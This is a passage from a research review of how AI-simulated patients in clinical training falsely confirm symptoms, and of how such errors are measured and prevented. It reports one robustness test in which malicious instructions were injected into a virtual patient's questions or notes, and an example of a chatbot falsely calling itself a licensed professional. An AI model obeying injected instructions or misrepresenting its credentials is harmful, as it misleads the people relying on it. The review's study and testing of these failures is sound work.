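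General descriptions did little to change the pattern. With a one-line persona, the patients varied only 16% as much as real people with the same totals. Adding a biography raised this to 23%, and telling the model that people with the same severity differ raised it to 29%. Giving it a target score and five real people's answer sheets raised it to 48%. In interviews, giving the model a real person's symptom profile restored half to two thirds of the variation in the profiles. Even then, the patients exaggerated. When the profile said that a symptom occurred on "several days", human raters scored it higher in 75% of cases.

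People who pretend to be ill don't seem to avoid answering "not at all" as models do. In a reanalysis of one study, students told to fake an injury for money gave that answer 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student gave it at most 37% as often.

### Mild depression that becomes worse in conversation

Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, saw a similar drift in interviews by medical students. Specialists wrote three patient scripts, one each for mild, moderate and severe depression, and GPT-4 played the patients with its randomness set very low. The researchers assigned each of 148 students to one patient for a 20-minute text interview in German, after which the students judged how severe the depression was. The researchers analysed 135 of the chats.

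The researchers picked 23 chats in which the student had misjudged the case, and two experts checked all 778 answers. The chatbot left its role in 53 answers, or 6.8%. Of these, 41 concerned the symptoms of depression, about 11% of the 384 answers that mattered for the diagnosis. The researchers also examined 34 misleading answers, and 33 of them made the patient seem more depressed than scripted, especially in mild cases. All the students recognised severe depression, but only 48% of those who interviewed the mild patient judged the severity correctly. Students often thought that patient had a loss of drive and low self-esteem, which the script didn't include.

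The 6.8% is a share of answers, not of chats, and it probably overstates the usual error rate because the researchers chose chats that had gone wrong. All but one of the 34 misleading answers overstated the patient's symptoms. This is less striking given that a severely depressed patient already has every symptom, and a symptom that the mild patient lacks can only be overstated. But the chatbot could also have left out symptoms that the mild patient did have.

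Ambiguous scripts may have caused some of the errors. Three further experts read the prompt for the moderate case, and all found loss of interest and changes in appetite, although the patient was meant to have neither. On their reading, the patient was severely depressed. These two symptoms account for 22 of the 41 times the chatbot departed from its role on depression symptoms, so it may sometimes have interpreted an ambiguous script reasonably. Its answers would still mislead a student, but the remedy would be a clearer script.

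In a small pilot reported in *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), expert raters also scored simulated patients as somewhat more severe than their set profiles, yet largely agreed that the behaviour was consistent with those profiles. Experts can therefore judge a simulated patient to be consistent with its profile even when it has drifted from it.

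If models fill in the typical case, naming the disease in the prompt should make false yeses more common. *ClinDEF* gives the patient a description of a disease that it "firmly believes" it has. *CP-Env* gives the patient a history and examination findings but withholds the laboratory results and final diagnosis. *ClinDEF* also tells the patient to improvise, so comparing the two benchmarks would not show how much hiding the diagnosis helps.

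Of the causes in the input, this one has the best evidence from models playing patients, although most of that evidence concerns gaps in the record.

### Misreading what the record rules out

The case entry "No chest pain" contains the words "chest pain". If the model connects the student's question with this entry but fails to account for the "no", the entry will help cause a false yes instead of preventing it. A list such as "No chest pain, breathlessness or night sweats" adds a difficulty because the single "no" applies to all three symptoms.

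Holderried and colleagues suspect that negative wording contributed to the drift they saw. Diagnostic manuals describe symptoms with phrases such as "decreased energy", so a script that says the patient does not have decreased energy contains a double negative. The researchers recommend a neutral heading, "energy", with a clear statement of whether the symptom is present. The advice is reasonable, but they didn't rerun the interviews with rewritten scripts, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from the model's tendency to drift toward the typical case.

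Other results limit how common such misreadings can be. When *The Average Patient* gave models real symptom profiles, the assessment system's ratings matched those profiles closely. Even if every mismatch came from the patient reporting an absent symptom, the system must still have rated roughly four fifths of the absent symptoms as absent. The interviewer followed a fixed script, though, and did not press the patient to confirm anything. In the depression study, every student who interviewed the mild patient also correctly noted the absence of a sleep disorder.

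The negative can be in the question instead, as in the student's "So no regular medicines?" Braun found differences between "Do you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?", which suggests that models don't handle the direction of a question reliably. Misread negation is a plausible cause, but it has little direct support from role-play so far.

### Personas that call for mistakes

Suppose the man's prompt adds that he is anxious and easily confused. The student asks, "Does the pain go into your arm?" An anxious man might well say yes. The prompt doesn't say what he is confused about, so the model has to decide which facts he gets wrong. Forgetfulness only requires the model to leave facts out, but confusion and anxiety can also lead it to add some.

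One case in *MedDialBench* shows how invented symptoms can lead to a wrong diagnosis. The patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs, with fever, rigidity and confusion. *MedDialBench* instructed the model playing the patient to deny some facts and fabricate others. It volunteered a pounding headache, a sore neck and diarrhoea. Headache and neck pain with a fever suggest meningitis, and four of the five doctor models diagnosed meningitis.

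No doctor had suggested the symptoms and the instructions called for invention, so this was not a false yes. It is weak evidence that a patient who is merely anxious or confused would also invent symptoms. Another script in the benchmark leaves the model much less to invent. It specifies which facts the patient withholds and why, such as embarrassment about vomiting. The patient reveals them only after the doctor asks directly, explains why they matter and offers reassurance. A persona written this way can make a patient difficult without requiring the model to invent symptoms.

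### When one false yes leads to another

Once the man has said that his chest hurts when he breathes in, that answer stays in the transcript, which the model reads again before every reply. If the student then asks, "Where exactly does it hurt?", the model can either name a place, which agrees with the man's earlier answer, or deny the pain, which agrees with the record.

A false yes also changes the student's behaviour. A good interviewer follows up a symptom by asking where it is, how bad it is and when it started, and each of those questions presupposes the symptom. A single false yes can therefore fill an interview with leading questions, even if the student began with a neutral "Any chest pain?"

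Something similar can happen inside a single reply. Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 replies in which two models had supported a false claim. The model expressed uncertainty while reasoning in 57% of them. In 82% of those, it made small errors while collecting evidence, and these carried through to a confident but wrong conclusion. Because the researchers looked only at failures, these figures don't measure how often a model corrects an early mistake.

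*The Patient Is Always Right?* provides some evidence against gradual build-up. Its doctor models made most of their changes of diagnosis after the first of the three objections. Without an objection, further conversation usually had little effect. When the patient asked only neutral questions, seven of the nine models abandoned a diagnosis they had rated as highly certain in at most 11.4% of conversations. But three turns is very short compared with the student chats that Holderried and colleagues examined, which had a median of 29 answers and an average of 2.3 departures from the role. If those departures tended to follow one another, that would support build-up, but the published counts don't give their order.

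### An experiment to separate the causes

The causes are hard to tell apart in ordinary interviews because they often lead to the same answer. The chest-pain question presupposes the pain, the pain fits pneumonia, and the record mentions it in a negative sentence. A controlled experiment could vary these one at a time.

The researchers would start with the man's record and ask about each symptom in three ways:

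- **Neutral:** "Do you have chest pain, or not?"
- **Leading:** "You have chest pain, don't you?"
- **Negative:** "No chest pain, then?"

Testers would ask each question in a new conversation, with the diagnosis of pneumonia in the prompt half the time. They would also ask about symptoms that the record supports, such as the patient's cough. Otherwise a simulated patient that denied every symptom would get a perfect score, and accepting the suggestion in "No chest pain, then?" would look like accuracy. Accepting the suggestion in "No cough, then?" is an error because the record includes a cough. The simulated patient should answer in full sentences, because a bare "yes" or "no" to a negative question is ambiguous.

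Let A(w, d) be the share of replies that accept a false suggestion when the wording w is leading or neutral and the diagnosis d is shown or hidden. The effect of leading wording is A(leading, d) − A(neutral, d), and the effect of naming the disease is A(w, shown) − A(w, hidden). If leading wording has a larger effect when the prompt names the disease, the two effects reinforce each other.

Three further changes would test the remaining causes.

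| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading question | Ask the leading version instead of the neutral one | More false acceptances, including of symptoms that don't fit the disease |
| Typical case | Name the disease in the prompt | More false acceptances of symptoms that fit it, even with neutral wording |
| Misread negation | Replace "No chest pain" with "Chest pain: absent" | Fewer false acceptances |
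| Persona | Add that the man is anxious and easily confused | More false acceptances with the record unchanged |
| Build-up | Insert an earlier false yes into the transcript | More false acceptances of related symptoms |

Hiding the diagnosis is an imperfect test, since a model can infer pneumonia from a cough and a fever. A more informative test would keep the symptoms the same and change the stated diagnosis from pneumonia to heart failure. If the model is filling in details from the typical case, it should then confirm swollen ankles more often. A general tendency to agree, perhaps from preference training, would not produce that change.

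To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 5% to 10%, the experiment would need about 435 independent replies in each condition. The replies should also cover many records, because hundreds of replies about one man with a cough would measure his case precisely but could not show whether the same causes matter for a patient with depression.

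## How a false yes is detected and counted

Such an experiment needs a checker, either a person or a program, to decide which replies are false acceptances. Short answers make this difficult. If the student asks, "Are your ankles swelling?" and the man answers, "Yes, a bit," the reply alone contains no medical fact to compare with the record, so a checker that reads only the reply will probably not flag it.

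### Turning a reply into claims

The checker therefore has to combine the question and the reply before it looks at the record. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rewrite the question and reply as one statement, including anything the question presupposes. "Are your ankles swelling?" and "Yes, a bit" become "The patient has slightly swollen ankles."
2. Split the statement into atomic claims, each of which makes a single assertion.
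3. Find the entries in the record that bear on each claim.
4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Note whether the questioner suggested the claim or the patient volunteered it.

Suggested claims with the label contradicted or unsupported count as hallucinated agreement.

| Exchange | Claims | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether his ankles are swelling, the man says, "Yes, a bit." | His ankles are swollen. | Unsupported |
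| Asked whether his chest pain is worse when he breathes in, he says, "Yes, and I've got a fever." | He has chest pain. It is worse when he breathes in. He has a fever. | Contradicted, contradicted, supported |
| Asked, "So no regular medicines?", he says, "No, none." | He takes no regular medicines. | Contradicted |

A checker that gave the chest-pain reply a single label might pass it because the fever is in the record. *VeriFact* (2025), a system that checks AI-written clinical text against health records, splits the text into atomic claims because one sentence can contain several claims that need different labels. Splitting adds its own errors, since a program can miss claims or extract them inconsistently.

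*VeriFact* has three similar labels: Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed. Most of its disagreements with human annotators were about whether a claim was Not Supported or Not Addressed. Confusing contradicted claims with unsupported ones in the same way would not change the total number of false yeses, because both count. But it would make it harder for a developer to tell whether a model is overriding its record or filling gaps in it.

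The number of unsupported claims also depends on how much the case author wrote. *VeriFact* would label much of the text about a newly registered patient Not Addressed, even if the patient and doctor know it is true, because the hospital has few records to check it against. Similarly, many reasonable answers will be unsupported if the case is only one paragraph long. Leaving these claims out of the count could miss many hallucinations. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), which set out rules for annotating errors in patient summaries, found that most hallucinations were unsupported facts.

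### Four ways to check a claim

| Method | How it works | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | A clinician or trained annotator reads the conversation beside the record | Slow, and annotators draw the line of "implies" in different places |
| Entailment model | A classifier decides whether the record entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither | Needs a complete statement, so it can't interpret a bare "yes" |
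| Slot matching | A program searches the replies for the value expected for each listed fact | Misses facts that have no slot |
| LLM judge | A language model reads the conversation, the record and a set of instructions | Results depend on which model is the judge |

Researchers often combine these methods. For example, an LLM judge can serve as the entailment model, and human annotators can check a sample of its labels. *VeriSim* gave human raters and an LLM judge the same yes-or-no questions, so their answers can be compared directly.

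### Checking sentence by sentence

*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) simulates emergency patients using real hospital data. Each patient's profile has 24 items, including allergies, medication, alcohol use and pain level. In the test of factual accuracy, GPT-4o mini interviewed patients with 52 profiles as the doctor, and eight models took turns playing the patient.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each of the patient's sentences with the conversation before it, so it could interpret a bare "yes". It skipped sentences without information, such as greetings. For each remaining sentence, it identified the relevant profile items and labelled the sentence as agreeing with them or contradicting them. It also marked any sentence that added a detail missing from the profile. For example, "I take aspirin every day" can match the profile's medication list but add a frequency that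 the list doesn't give.

| Patient model | Sentences contradicting the profile, as a share of those about a profile item | Sentences adding a detail, as a share of those with information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 3.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.6% | 46.8% |
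| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.1% | 45.3% |

The two smallest models contradicted their profiles most often, but the contradiction rates leave out false yeses about things the profile doesn't mention, such as the swollen ankles. Kyung and colleagues would count those as added details, which they allow so that the conversation can continue. They had four clinicians rate the plausibility of the added details instead, and those from Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.91 out of 4. A high plausibility score doesn't rule out false yeses, because a model that fills in the typical case will invent plausible symptoms.

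The share of sentences with added details does not measure the rate of false yeses either, because the judge did not record whether the doctor had suggested the detail. Saying "sharp pain" when the profile has only "pain" counts as an addition in both cases.

For allergies, family history, medical devices and medication, the judge assumed that the profile was complete, so a patient could deny taking an unlisted drug without adding new information. It treated other missing details as unknown. This compromise is sensible because a medication list is usually meant to be complete, but no record lists every symptom a patient lacks.

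Many of the contradictions by Llama 3.3 70B were harmless. Some patients came to hospital because of pain that had faded by the time staff recorded a pain level of zero. Others described a symptom as sudden although it had begun two weeks earlier, and both could be true. One kind of error came from the profiles, which could list a patient as both widowed and caring for a spouse. The 1.9% therefore includes some false alarms.

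It is less clear how many real contradictions the judge, Gemini, missed. The researchers labelled 411 sentences by hand. Where Gemini had found the right profile item, it correctly distinguished agreement from contradiction 98% of the time. But if contradictions were as rare in this sample as in the main results, a judge that never reported one would also have been right 94 to 98% of the time.

The check on added details is more informative. Gemini found 86% of the sentences that contained an added detail, with 84% precision. GPT-4o found only 64%, with 89% precision. The same patients would have appeared to invent less if GPT-4o had been the judge.

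### Checking medical concepts

In *Advancing AI Trustworthiness Through Patient Simulation*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) counted medical concepts instead of sentences. Their simulated patients tested a chatbot that helps people with depression choose an antidepressant. For each reply, the patient model (GPT-4.1) listed the relevant facts from its profile and marked where it expressed each one. Annotators labelled the marked concepts accurate or inaccurate, and flagged any other medical content as unsupported if it was not in the profile.

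An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, applied this scheme to 8,210 concepts from 500 conversations and labelled 96.6% accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported. These figures mainly show that the model can put a fact into words once it has found that fact in the profile. They are weaker evidence about false yeses, because if the chatbot asks, "Do you take ibuprofen?" and the patient answers "yes", the reply contains no medical term to flag unless the annotator also considers the question.

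The share of unsupported content varied widely with the patient's assigned behaviour, from 0.4% of concepts for cooperative patients and 0.7% for hostile ones to 10.0% for distracted ones. Most of the unsupported content that annotators found was passing mentions of things like Tylenol, vitamins or a headache. Distracted patients are supposed to wander off topic, but they can do so without inventing medicines.

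Two annotators, one with a graduate degree in psychology and the other a nurse practitioner, checked 1,786 of the concepts. Nearly all the simulator's own concepts were accurate, so the researchers had first replaced 292 of the 1,786 with similar but wrong ones, such as "prediabetes" for "diabetes mellitus". Across all 1,786, kappa was 0.73 between the annotators and 0.78 between human and judge labels. On the replaced concepts alone, these fell to 0.30 and 0.24. Kappa tends to be low when most items belong to one class, which explains some of the fall, but the annotators still disagreed on about a quarter of the replaced concepts.

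Accepting chest pain when the record rules it out is a cruder error than these substitutions and should be easier to spot. The results for unsupported content are more relevant. The annotators found 109 cases and the judge found 76, with an F1 score of 0.58 against the human labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the 109 cases are the reference, the judge found about half of them, and roughly three in ten of its flags were wrong. The overall figure of 2.3% is therefore probably too low.

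### Matching answers to slots

In *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, Harada (2026) used a program instead of a judge to check the answers. Five invented Japanese cases, including pneumonia and heart failure, each listed 10 to 12 facts, or slots, for a student to find out. The program sent GPT-4o mini the same ten questions in every conversation and searched its answers for each fact, allowing for common paraphrases and spelling variants.

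Harada ran 100 conversations in each of six conditions. One used clean questions and another used questions with typing errors. In the other four, a malicious instruction appeared in either the question or an attached note, with or without a filter to remove it. F1 here combines the share of the listed facts that the patient gave with the share of the patient's stated facts that were right.

| Input | Slot F1 | Facts given in answer to the intended question | Forbidden facts revealed per conversation |
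|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.947 | 94.6% | 0.60 |
| Typing errors | 0.941 | 82.3% | 0.64 |
| Malicious instruction in the question | 0.098 | 7.7% | 0.03 |
| The same, with a filter | 0.945 | 94.2% | 0.61 |
| Malicious instruction in an attached note | 0.946 | 95.2% | 0.60 |
| The same, with a filter | 0.944 | 94.0% | 0.60 |

The forbidden facts are those, such as the diagnosis, that the patient should not reveal too early. Revealing them early is a different fault from a false yes, because the facts are true.

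Contradictions were rare, averaging between 0 and 0.07 per conversation. But the questions were about facts in the case, so the patient had few chances to agree to a false one. The program would also miss a false yes about swollen ankles unless the case had a slot for ankles.

When the question contained a malicious instruction, the number of forbidden facts fell almost to zero, but only because the patient stopped giving facts from the case. Researchers should therefore report error rates together with how much of the record the patient conveyed.

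### A probe set for false yeses

Ordinary interviews can make the problem look rarer than it is. Let q be the share of questions that suggest something the record does not support, and f the share of those questions that get a false yes. The share of all replies that are false yeses is then

q × f.

If 5% of questions suggest an absent fact and the patient accepts 30% of these suggestions, 1.5% of its replies are false yeses. A patient that accepts only 3% would have the same overall rate if half the questions suggested an absent fact. Researchers therefore can't tell from the overall rate whether a patient is easily led or faced many misleading questions. They need to know how often the questioner suggested absent facts, or choose the questions themselves.

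*MentalHospital* has the closest existing set of test questions, with twelve for each of 20 psychiatric cases. Each question is open-ended, asks about a specific fact, or contains a false assumption. Hallucination rates ranged from 3.1% to 9.0%, depending on how the researchers built the simulated patient, but the published rates combine all three kinds of question. If a third of the questions contained false assumptions and caused all the errors, an overall rate of 8% would mean a rate of 24% on those questions.

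A test set designed for hallucinated agreement could keep the questions fixed and change the record. One version of the man's record would list chest pain, another would rule it out, and a third would not mention it. Testers would ask about chest pain twice for each version, once neutrally and once with a leading question, using the same two wordings throughout. Because the symptom and the illness stay the same, any difference in the answers between versions must come from the record or from chance. The table gives invented results for four simulated patients.

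| Simulated patient | "Yes" when the record lists the symptom | "Yes" when the record rules it out | "Yes" when the record doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the record | 98% | 2% | 5% |
| Fills in the typical case | 98% | 2% | 80% |
| Agrees with everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Denies everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting the rate of yes answers for ruled-out symptoms from the rate for listed ones gives a simple measure of whether the patient uses its record. The difference is 96 points for the first two patients and zero for the others. It doesn't show that the second patient invents symptoms, so researchers need to report the rate for unmentioned symptoms separately.

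Testers should also repeat each question in several conversations. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), simulated patients matched their profiles on 18 of 20 yes-or-no fields across 16 interviews. In one of the two errors, the patient mentioned drinking wine occasionally, which contradicted a profile that listed no alcohol use. The other error concerned past psychotherapy, which the profile did not mention. The same patient reported it in one session and denied it in two others. Each answer was believable on its own, and only comparing the sessions showed that the model was making them up.

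Probe questions do not show how often false yeses will occur in a normal interview, because many are deliberately about facts absent from the record. To estimate that frequency, researchers would multiply the error rate for each kind of question by how often students ask it.

### Rates per claim, reply and conversation

Published rates also use different denominators. In the tests by Kyung and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B produced 31 sentences that contradicted a profile, which give very different percentages depending on the denominator.

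| Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|
| 2,087 sentences with information | 1.5% |
| 1,654 sentences about a profile item | 1.9% |
| 806 replies | Up to 3.8% |
| 52 conversations | Up to 60% |

The last two are upper limits because one reply or conversation can contain several of the sentences.

*Think Like a Doctor* reports that 0.75% of its simulated patient's turns contradicted the profile. Three annotators checked all 265 turns in 45 conversations, so 0.75% is two turns, in at most two conversations (4.4%). With so few errors, the true rate per turn could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. Shawon and colleagues report 96.6% accuracy at the concept level. With about 16 concepts in each conversation, that is roughly one inaccurate or unsupported concept for every two conversations.

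These rates cannot be compared directly. A claim-level rate also falls if the patient talks more, because each extra true statement enlarges the denominator. In a rate per reply, a reply with three false claims counts the same as a reply with one. For a student, the most important figure may be the share of interviews that contain at least one false yes, since a single one can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

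That share rises quickly with the number of questions. Suppose a student asks 12 questions about absent facts, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false yes. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

To bring it down to 5%, the chance of a false yes on each question would have to be about 0.4%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice, they may cluster, because a false yes can lead to follow-up questions and some records may be harder for the model to follow. In an extreme case, one patient in ten accepts every suggestion and the rest accept none. The rate per question is still 10%, but only 10% of interviews contain a false yes. Researchers should therefore count affected conversations directly instead of calculating the number from the rate per question.

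### How far automatic checkers can be trusted

A checker that works well on general text may not work on medical conversations. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on summaries of conversations between patients and clinicians, and general-purpose detectors struggled to find the errors. Detectors that did well on deliberately created errors also didn't reliably do well on errors that models made on their own. A developer who tests a checker only on planted false yeses could therefore overestimate how well it will do in real use.

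LLM judges can disagree with one another too. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small open-weight models (7 to 13 billion parameters) label answers to medical questions. The average kappa between them was only 0.118. Two of the models agreed on 97.6% of the labels in one category, but their kappa was zero because both almost always answered "no".

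This result doesn't show that judges are equally unreliable at checking records, because the models had no record to consult. They were deciding whether an answer recommended home care, a medical visit, or tests and specialists. Shawon and colleagues gave a much stronger model a clear reference and found good agreement with humans. But in the study of small models, two judges reached opposite, statistically significant conclusions about how writing style affected the same set of answers, which supports the researchers' advice to use several judges and publish how well they agree.

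A judge that reads the question may also fault a reply for what the question says. Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, tested a simulated counselling client with 164 messages, including some whose answers were not in its character description and others that were deliberately strange or rude. GPT-4 rated 24.4% of the replies as out of character, while three human raters gave that label to between 1.2% and 8.5%. Most of the replies that GPT-4 rejected were answers to the strange or rude messages, and its objection was usually to the counsellor's message.

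A leading question with a false assumption might also cause the judge to penalise a patient who correctly denied the chest pain. To reduce this risk, one model could turn the question and reply into a plain claim, and another could compare that claim with the record without seeing the conversation.

Judges can also be too lenient when a false claim takes up only a few words, and a false yes takes up even fewer. In one example from *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a mental-health chatbot described itself as "a licensed mental health professional", but an LLM judge still called the reply "mostly accurate". The researchers' detector caught this claim but missed another reply in which the chatbot referred to a "mental health professional (like me)".

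A judge can only identify unsupported claims if it can leave a question open. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, clinicians left half of their evaluation fields unclear or unaddressed, while a language model was more likely to give a definite answer on the same interviews. A judge with the same tendency would label too many claims as supported or contradicted.

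Even a fairly good checker can give a misleading rate when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are false yeses, and the checker catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the correct replies. It will flag 16 real errors and about 20 correct replies, giving an apparent rate of 3.6% instead of 2%. If researchers know how often the checker makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for this:

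true rate = (flagged rate − a) / (recall − a),

where a is the share of correct replies that the checker wrongly flags. Here the formula gives (0.036 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2%.

To estimate recall, researchers need human labels for errors that the model made on its own. If 2% of ordinary replies contain such an error, annotators would have to read about 2,500 replies to find 50. They can find them much faster in replies to a probe set, because far more of its questions give the model a chance to make the error.

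## Tying the reply to the record before it is written

A checker finds false yeses after the model produces them. Developers can also try to prevent them by limiting what the model sees or what it may answer. The loosest method is a prompt instruction, which the model might not follow. Stricter methods show the model only the relevant part of the record, make it query a database, or require it to cite an entry with each reply. All these methods need a policy for questions the record doesn't answer.

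### Instructions for a silent record

In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) tested AI doctors on patients played by Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open-weight model. Their prompt forbids the patient to invent or assume anything. If the profile lacks a detail, the patient must answer that it isn't the case, that they don't have it, or that they don't recall it. For example, if the profile doesn't mention headaches, the patient should answer, "No, I don't have any headaches." This rule mostly follows the closed-world reading of silence, but it also allows "I don't recall."

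*ClinDEF* uses GPT-5 to play the patient. The model first judges whether the question is relevant to the patient's disease and whether the symptom applies. It then marks its answer positive or negative, and improvises if the patient's information doesn't fully match the question.

The table shows how the man with the cough and fever would probably answer under each prompt, if the model followed it exactly. His record doesn't mention phlegm, which is common in pneumonia.

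| Student's question | Deny or not recall | Judge relevance and improvise |
|---|---|---|
| "The chest pain is worse when you breathe in, isn't it?" | Denies the pain | Denies it if the model goes by his record, confirms it if the model goes by the disease |
| "Are you coughing up phlegm?" | "No" | "Yes", with an invented colour |
| "Are your ankles swelling?" | "No" | "No", because it doesn't fit pneumonia |
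| "So no regular medicines?" | Mentions the metformin | Mentions the metformin if his record is in the prompt |

The last condition matters because the prompt printed in *ClinDEF* has slots only for a disease description and the doctor's question. The main text describes replies as strictly constrained by the patient's case, but a prompt with only a general description of pneumonia wouldn't show that this man has no chest pain. The prompt also has no slot for the earlier conversation, so the patient could invent yellow phlegm in one reply and deny it in the next.

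A simulated patient that denies everything not in the record replaces false yeses with invented denials, while one that improvises gives false yeses that fit the disease. One that always says "I don't know" avoids both errors but tells the student little.

### Which error misleads the doctor more

The diagnostic system that Saley and colleagues built gives a way to compare a false yes with a false no. It assumes that one disease D is responsible and updates its probability from the patient's answers:

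P(D | answers) ∝ P(D | risk factors) × ∏ P(symptom present | D) × ∏ P(symptom absent | D).

The first product covers the symptoms the patient confirmed, and the second covers those the patient denied. A symptom the patient neither confirmed nor denied has no effect.

In one of the paper's examples, the system estimates that tuberculosis causes fever in 76.5% of cases, and it sets the chance of fever at 0.1% for a disease with no link to it. A false "no" to fever therefore divides the odds of tuberculosis against that disease by about four, while a false "yes" multiplies them by about 765. The 0.1% is unrealistically low for such a common symptom, but even at 5%, a false "yes" would multiply the odds by about 15. Both errors distort this comparison, but the false "yes" distorts it more.

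Saley and colleagues also tested a patient with a mixed policy for missing facts. It chose at random between giving a plausible answer consistent with the diagnosis, saying the information was unavailable, and expressing uncertainty. The table shows how often three AI doctors, without help from the diagnostic system, ranked the right diagnosis first.

| Doctor model | Synthetic cases: denying / mixed patient | Lung cases: denying / mixed patient | Abdominal cases: denying / mixed patient |
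|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 21% / 18% | 17% / 16% | 43% / 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% / 34% | 38% / 37% | 52% / 64% |
| Qwen 122B | 66% / 57% | 58% / 60% | 76% / 80% |

The mixed policy made the synthetic cases harder. Each one has a structured list of symptoms, so a symptom missing from the list is presumably absent and "no" is the right answer. The lung and abdominal cases come from real hospital discharge notes, which may not list every symptom. In those cases, denying every unrecorded symptom gave the doctors little or no advantage. With only 197 lung cases, differences of one or two points could be chance.

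Qwen3 8B's rise from 52% to 64% on the 599 abdominal cases is too large to be chance. A likely reason is that an answer consistent with the diagnosis is a hint, and the doctor model had only four diseases to choose from. Saley and colleagues did not test the three kinds of reply separately, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, a simulated patient that fills in missing details from a typical case of the disease can make a doctor model look better than it is.

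### Gaps that instructions leave

A prompt can forbid the patient from falsely answering yes to questions but still encourage him to agree with false statements. The patient in Saley and colleagues must politely accept whatever the doctor thinks is wrong with him, without arguing. If he has no chest pain and the student asks, "Do you have chest pain?", he should say no. But if the student says, "Your chest pain sounds like pleurisy," the same prompt encourages him to answer, "Okay, thank you, doctor," which accepts the pain as well as the diagnosis. A narrower rule would let the patient accept the doctor's opinions but have him correct any mistake about his own symptoms and history.

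An instruction to follow the record also fails when the record is out of date. The patient prompt in *CP-Env* tells the model to answer from its case and has no rule for missing details. In one published conversation, a specialist asks a patient with a scalp lump for the reports of four scans that the simulated hospital has already done. The patient, played by GPT-OSS-120B, replies that it has had none of them. This answer is consistent with its case, which leaves out test results, but false in the simulation. To prevent such denials, developers would need to add events to the patient's record as they happen.

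There is little evidence on how well these prompts work. Saley and colleagues mainly score the doctors' diagnoses rather than the truth of the patient's replies. For *ClinDEF*, five clinicians reviewed 200 simulated cases and judged 93.5% realistic and medically consistent. However, they checked whether the replies fitted the disease's characteristic features, so they would have accepted the man's invented phlegm.

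*ClinDEF* also reports that replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the patient hardly changed the ranking of the doctor models, with rank correlations of about 0.95. But this comparison changed the patient model and kept the same policy, so the rankings could agree even if all three patients were inventing symptoms in similar ways.

### Showing the model only part of the record

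If the whole record is in the prompt, the model has to find the right entry or notice that there isn't one. A selection step does this separately. For the chest-pain question, it would pass on only "no chest pain". For the ankle question, it would pass on nothing, which signals explicitly that the record has no relevant entry.

*MentalHospital* gives the model playing a psychiatric patient a prompt that lists the events in the patient's complaint by name, such as poor sleep that began two years ago, but leaves out the details. When the doctor asks what happened, when it started or how bad it was, the model must first search for that event with a command. It then receives a short first-person account, or "memory", and answers from that. A separate set of instructions, based on the patient's recorded mental state, controls mood, tone and behaviour.

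The researchers compared this design with a simple prompt containing the record, and with versions that had only the memories or only the instructions on behaviour. Coverage is the share of the recorded evidence that the patient conveyed, and realism is a rating from 1 to 5.

| Patient | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in a simple prompt | 72.4% | 7.8% | 2.12 |
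| Behaviour instructions only | 72.4% | 9.0% | 4.12 |
| Memories only | 84.8% | 4.5% | 3.55 |
| Both | 88.9% | 3.1% | 4.17 |

With selected memories alone, the patient hallucinated less, conveyed more of its record and seemed more realistic than with the simple prompt. The behaviour instructions alone nearly doubled realism but did not make the patient more accurate. Hallucinations rose slightly, though this could be chance in a test of 20 cases.

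The memories also add details that are missing from the original record. The event list has only "poor sleep", while the matching memory describes tossing and turning, waking in the middle of the night and feeling exhausted the next day. If the doctor asks, "Do you wake during the night?", the patient already has an answer. Some of the improvement may come from filling gaps in advance. This is useful because a clinician can review the added details once, and the patient can then give the same answer in every interview. But researchers must decide whether to check replies against the original record or the expanded one, since the original doesn't support details that appear only in the memory.

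The search is also optional, since the prompt describes it as unnecessary for greetings, simple questions and questions that the patient has already answered. "Are your ankles swelling?" is a simple question, so a model could answer yes without searching. Anyone using this design to prevent false yeses should require a search for every question about a symptom, including yes-or-no questions.

*MentalHospital* has a much stricter rule for test results. The doctor requests tests by name, and a separate model returns only stored results that clearly match. It may not infer a result, combine results or add an explanation, and if it finds no match, it returns "NONE". According to the doctor's prompt, "NONE" may mean that nobody did the test or that the test found nothing abnormal. The interface prevents invented results, but the doctor still has to decide which of the two meanings applies.

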